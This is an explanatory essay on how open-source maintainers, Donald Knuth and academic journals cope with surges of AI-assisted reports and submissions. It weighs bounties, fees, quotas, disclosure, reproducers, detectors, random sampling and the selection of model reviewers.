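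In November 2026 curl received a single email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important free software for security flaws. The project had asked to join because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in curl, as Stenberg explains in his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five of the 45 and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it described. The confirmed share of 11% isn't quite comparable with the earlier 15%, because the project had meanwhile become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. None of the five was serious, and Stenberg may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. Ignoring such reports would still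 be risky, given the high-severity flaw Anthropic found earlier.

Many people also run the same tools on the same code and find the same flaws. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network program HAProxy, has seen one flaw reported on several consecutive days, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Maintainers usually keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, but Tarreau thinks secrecy is pointless when anyone with a common tool can find the flaw the next day.

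Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has a similar problem, with far fewer people to share the work. Volunteers around the world look for mistakes in his books, and he offers reward cheques for errors. In late 2026, he announced a temporary moratorium in *Recent News* (Knuth, 2026) because the rise of AI had brought him more reports than he could handle. He doesn't say how many were right, wrong or duplicates. Some AI-assisted reports have been useful to him, since he also thanks a reader who used Claude to find a serious bug in one of his older programs. But the number of reports alone can be too much for one author. If each report takes 15 minutes to check, 20 reports a day take five hours, even if they are all correct.

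### More papers at a management journal

In *More Versus Better* (2026), the AI task force of Organization Science, a leading management research journal, analysed all 6,957 initial submissions since 2021 and 10,389 reviews. WashU, the editor-in-chief's university, reports in *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026) that submissions have risen 42% since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while the quality of the writing has fallen. The Brighter Side of News' *AI is flooding peer review* reports that many of the papers were harder to read and had more jargon, and that papers with more AI writing were rejected more often. Editors rejected close to 70% of the papers with high AI use without sending them to reviewers, according to the University of Oregon.

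These early rejections protect reviewers only partly. Suppose submissions rise from 100 papers a month to 142, and the extra 42 are all heavily AI-written. If editors reject 70% of those without review, about 13 still go to reviewers. With three reviewers per paper, that adds nearly 40 unpaid reviews a month. More than 30% of the journal's reviews also contained some AI writing, and WashU reports that these were harder to read and dealt more with theory and less with data.

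The task force identified AI writing with the detector Pangram. EdexLive's *AI use in scientific submissions to major academic journal up by 42%* gives Pangram's reported accuracy on human text as 99.84%, which would mean about 11 false alarms if people had written all 6,957 submissions. False alarms therefore can't explain why most submissions contained some AI writing by February 2026. But a detector responds to wording, so it can't show whether a model supplied the argument or only translated it into English. EdexLive also describes the texts as abstracts, and an author may have used a model to tidy only the abstract.

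The detector can also miss skilful use of AI. Pangram flagged only 3% of the literary passages from models that Chakrabarty and colleagues had trained on one author's works. Some of the journal's papers with low AI scores may also have been written with a lot of help from a model. The journal's figures are therefore better evidence about conspicuous AI writing than about AI use in general. They also don't show that AI made the papers worse, since authors with weak results may rely on it more, and editors may reject a paper partly because they recognise the AI style.

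Submissions may have grown less in other fields. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, estimates that 25% to 50% of economics working papers contained AI writing by summer 2026, but he finds less dramatic growth in submissions to economics and finance journals and conferences.

### Closing the channel, charging a fee or setting a quota

Knuth's moratorium saves him all the time he would have spent on reports, and nobody can get around it. But it shuts out readers who find mistakes by working through exercises by hand, so mistakes may stay in the books longer.

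Ending curl's bounty was a milder step, because people could still send reports, but it removed a strong reason to send bad ones. The payments averaged about $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability, so a sender whose reports had a 1% chance of success could expect $11.50 for each, which is good pay if a chatbot writes the report in a minute. The drawback was that skilled researchers, who might spend days on a real flaw, would no longer be paid.

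Reports fell substantially after the bounty ended, but Stenberg couldn't tell whether this was because of the money or his simultaneous move to a different reporting platform. He moved back in March, still without rewards, and reports soon returned in greater numbers than before. They were also much better, which he attributes mainly to improved AI tools. Maintainers of other projects noticed the same change, so the improvement is weak evidence that ending payments raises quality.

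A fee might have kept the good researchers. If each report had cost $20 to submit, the sender with a 1% chance would have lost money on average, while a careful researcher with a 15% chance would have gained about $150. Stenberg decided against a fee because taking payments from many countries is complicated, disputed charges create more work, and some people with real findings wouldn't pay. A company testing its scanner on other people's software could also easily afford the fee. And without a bounty, people would be paying to help the project.

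Recipients can also limit how much one person sends. In *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, Stenberg writes that contributors to curl may now have only two proposed changes open at a time, whether or not they use AI. This spreads the work out and encourages people to finish one change before starting another, but it delays good fixes as much as bad ones. The limit also depends on each person having only one account. When Stenberg tried banning people who sent AI reports, they could open a new account the next day, according to LWN, a news site about free software. Limiting vulnerability reports would be riskier than limiting proposed changes, because a delayed report might describe a serious flaw.

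### Asking for a declaration or for proof

The form for curl's security reports once asked senders whether they had used AI. According to LWN, this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. A declaration saves the recipient time only if the recipient treats declared texts differently, which leaves honest senders worse off than those who keep quiet. Declarations also stop being informative once everyone uses AI. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI to some extent. Even truthful answers would not have helped him decide which to read first.

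A journal may instead ask about AI use to hold authors responsible for what they submit. The Journal of Econometrics requires authors to name any AI tool they used in preparing a manuscript and what they used it for, in a statement published with the article. Goldsmith-Pinkham quotes the journal's sample wording, in which authors also confirm that they have reviewed the content and take full responsibility for it. Editors still have as much to read, and authors can sign without checking anything, but they can't then blame the tool if a reference turns out to be invented.

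Proof is more useful than a declaration because the recipient can test it. For a software flaw, the usual proof is a reproducer, a short program or series of steps that makes the fault happen. A maintainer can run a reproducer to see whether the fault occurs, but has to compare a description with the code. Writing a reproducer used to be one of the hardest parts of a report, but Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two". Asking for one therefore deters fewer people now, though it still exposes invented faults. The requirement also shuts out users who saw a program crash once and can't make it happen again.

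A reproducer proves that a fault exists, but not that it matters. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, complains that AI models produce strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use, and that senders then report every oddity as a vulnerability. Requiring proof has shifted the work from checking whether a claim is true to deciding whether it is important.

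### Filters, reputations and public help

A journal could use a detector to reject papers with high AI scores. This would save editors from reading many weak papers but also shut out researchers who have good results and use AI to write in a second language. The Organization Science study found that research teams at institutions in non-English-speaking countries and newcomers to the field were most likely to use AI in writing, and that they didn't benefit from it in review. Authors who know how to vary a model's style could get past the detector.

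A model that reviews the content is a fairer filter, if its reviews are good enough. King and Worthington claim in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026) that AI reviews are now good enough. They also describe the largest use so far, at the AAAI-26 conference, where each of 22,977 papers received one labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. This gave the people who read the reviews more information but didn't replace any human reading. To save time, a conference would have to let the AI review decide which papers people don't read, and authors would then have a reason to write for the model.

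The curl maintainers run AI tools on their own code and have let Anthropic scan it too. Stenberg thinks that if they hadn't asked for that scan, other people would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately. Scanning can therefore reduce duplicate reports, but the maintainers still have to assess each finding themselves.

A recipient can judge the sender instead of the text. Narayanan's best evidence for this is a 2025 study by Cui, Dias and Ye of Yale, who analysed 5 million cover letters on Freelancer.com. Using AI raised applicants' chance of a response by 3.56 percentage points, or 51%, which implies a rise from about 7% to 10.5%. The correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer responded fell by about half, and employers relied more on applicants' previous work.

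A record of past work is quick to check and takes longer to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have one. If curl had required one, it would have lost useful contributions. By 21 November 2026, the project had accepted code from more than 200 people that year, more than in any earlier year. Five newcomers had already had at least ten changes accepted, and many of the contributors evidently had help from AI, according to *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026. People can also build a record dishonestly, for example by having a model make a series of easy corrections before they submit something harmful.

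Since 26 October, curl has handled all but the more serious vulnerability reports in public, where anyone can help assess them. Over 90% of submissions in recent years would have been public under this rule. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he expects more people to share it. Public reports should also reduce duplicates, because senders can check whether someone has already reported a flaw. But attackers can also read about minor flaws before users have the fix.

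Volunteers have since taken on many of the reported bugs and proposed fixes for them. Stenberg welcomes this, but he now spends more of his time reviewing their changes.

### Checking a random sample

Many recipients already leave some texts unchecked. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports a finding by ProjectDiscovery, a security company, that nearly half of security teams at organisations with at least 5,000 employees close or postpone reported vulnerabilities without fully verifying them, because they lack time. A team that skips whatever looks unimportant won't learn how often it is wrong unless it fully checks a random sample of what it skips.

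Suppose a share q of a large collection of texts is faulty. The chance that n randomly chosen texts are all free of faults is

(1 − q)^n

If 1% of texts are faulty, a sample of 300 will contain no faulty texts only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). Finding no faults in 300 texts therefore puts the fault rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 texts without a fault. One faulty text among the 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

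These bounds assume that the checker recognises every fault. If the checker notices only a share s of the faulty texts, the number of clean readings needed rises to about

3 / (q × s)

If a checker notices half the faulty texts, 300 clean readings show only that the fault rate is below 2%, and the limit rises to 5% if the checker notices a fifth. If the checker can't recognise a kind of fault at all, such as a false claim in an unfamiliar subject, no number of clean readings can show how common it is. A recipient can estimate the share of faulty texts a checker notices by mixing texts with known faults into the sample, though these may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

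Nobody has ever reported a mistake in Knuth's answers to several of the difficult exercises in his books. He suspects that this is because nobody has checked the details, so he asks readers to write to him if they have read one of these answers very carefully and believe it is completely correct. Such a letter gives him evidence that somebody checked the answer, which he can't get from a lack of error reports.

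Checking only a sample of texts excludes no senders, but it misses most of the faulty texts. An office that handles thousands of routine letters may accept that, but the curl project can't, because a real vulnerability stays in the program if nobody reads the report about it. A sample also gives the fault rate for the whole collection, not for each sender. If one sender in 100 is a fraud and everyone sends the same amount, the overall fault rate may be only 1% even though everything from that sender is false.

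When a recipient checks only a sample of texts, people can get false claims accepted by sending many. If the recipient checks one text in ten, someone who sends ten false claims has a 35% chance that none is checked (0.9^10), and on average nine of the ten are accepted. If the recipient rejects all ten after detecting one falsehood, the average falls to 3.5. Rejecting all ten is possible only if the recipient can tell that they came from the same person, so fake accounts make this rule less effective, as they do bans and quotas.

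### Deciding which texts to check

A random sample measures the fault rate, but it spends most of its effort on texts that would have been accepted anyway. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, use cheap model checkers for the clear cases and keep the expensive check mainly for the doubtful ones. They designed the method for a continuous stream of answers from language models. It works as follows:

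1. A cheap checker gives an answer a score for how likely it is to be correct. The method combines this score with how many of the other answers to the same question agree.
2. If the combined score is above an upper line, the answer is accepted. Below a lower line, it is rejected.
3. Answers between the two lines get the expensive check.
4. A small random share of the accepted and rejected answers also get the expensive check, and the results are used to move the lines.

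Suppose a quick checker accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, rejects 200 and is unsure about 200. If the thorough check is used on the 200 unsure answers and a random 5% of the other 800, it is needed for 240 answers instead of 1,000. If one of the 30 randomly checked accepted answers is wrong, about 20 of the 600 probably are. Without the random checks, a quick checker that was too lenient could go on accepting wrong answers indefinitely, because nothing would reveal its mistakes.

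The random checks also keep the share of wrong answers that are accepted near a chosen target, such as 5%. For that target, a wrong answer found above the upper line moves the line up, and one found below it moves the line down a nineteenth as much, after an adjustment for how often each group is checked. The two movements balance when one wrong answer in 20 is above the line. The target is a share of the wrong answers, not of all accepted answers. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, about 15 of those 300 will be accepted.

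Hajihashemi and Shen also let the method choose among several cheap checkers, and it more often uses those that have been accurate for their price. They report higher accuracy at lower cost than with any single checker on mathematical, logical and factual questions. Those questions had known answers, so the expensive check was always right, whereas an expert reader can be wrong. An editor with one manuscript also has no other answers to compare it with. But the basic arrangement would suit a journal or a claims office that already uses a model to sort what arrives. People would read the doubtful cases, plus a few of the clear ones to see whether senders had learned how to get past the model.

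### Deciding who checks

A recipient who has chosen what to check must also choose a checker. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) shows how choosing one by how well it answers questions alone can fail. Two language models each answered 803 of the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Both then reviewed a third model's answers to those questions and could change them.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Correct after review |
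|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 786 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |

The two models corrected about the same number of mistakes, but Haiku 4.5 made nearly twice as many correct answers wrong. A team that chose Haiku 4.5 would have ended up with worse answers than if it had skipped the review. The team could not have predicted this from the model's score when working alone, because a reviewer who has read someone else's answer may respond differently from one who hasn't.

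The team therefore has to test candidates on actual reviewing, which requires some verified answers. To compare two candidates, it only needs to verify answers to the questions on which their final answers differ, because the rest can't affect which candidate scores higher. Suppose they differ on 60 of 1,000 questions. If one leads by 21 after the team has verified 40 of these, the other can't catch up on the remaining 20, and the team can stop.

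When reviews cost money, a team can also save by buying the review before the verified answer. Suppose a review costs one unit, a verified answer costs four, and a reviewer agrees with the original answer three times in four. If the team buys the review first, it needs the verified answer only when the reviewer disagrees, so it spends an average of 1 + ¼ × 4 = 2 units per question, compared with four if it starts with the verified answer.

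Bui and Mai also developed a method for choosing which answer to verify next, but it saved little, needing 6.9% fewer verified answers than the best fixed order on general-knowledge questions and 1.2% fewer on numerical reports. Testing the reviewers on real reviews helped more. Reviewers chosen with these tests were 2.94 percentage points more accurate on new general-knowledge questions than those chosen by their scores alone, but no more accurate on the numerical reports. All the reviewers were models, but an editor could keep the same record for people, counting how often each person's changes corrected a text and how often they made it worse.

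Such a comparison shows only which reviewer is better. In another test, two procedures disagreed on five of 48 reports about electricity demand in Singapore. Verifying those five was enough to prove that the procedures were equally accurate. When Bui and Mai verified all 48, they found that each procedure had been right on only eight.
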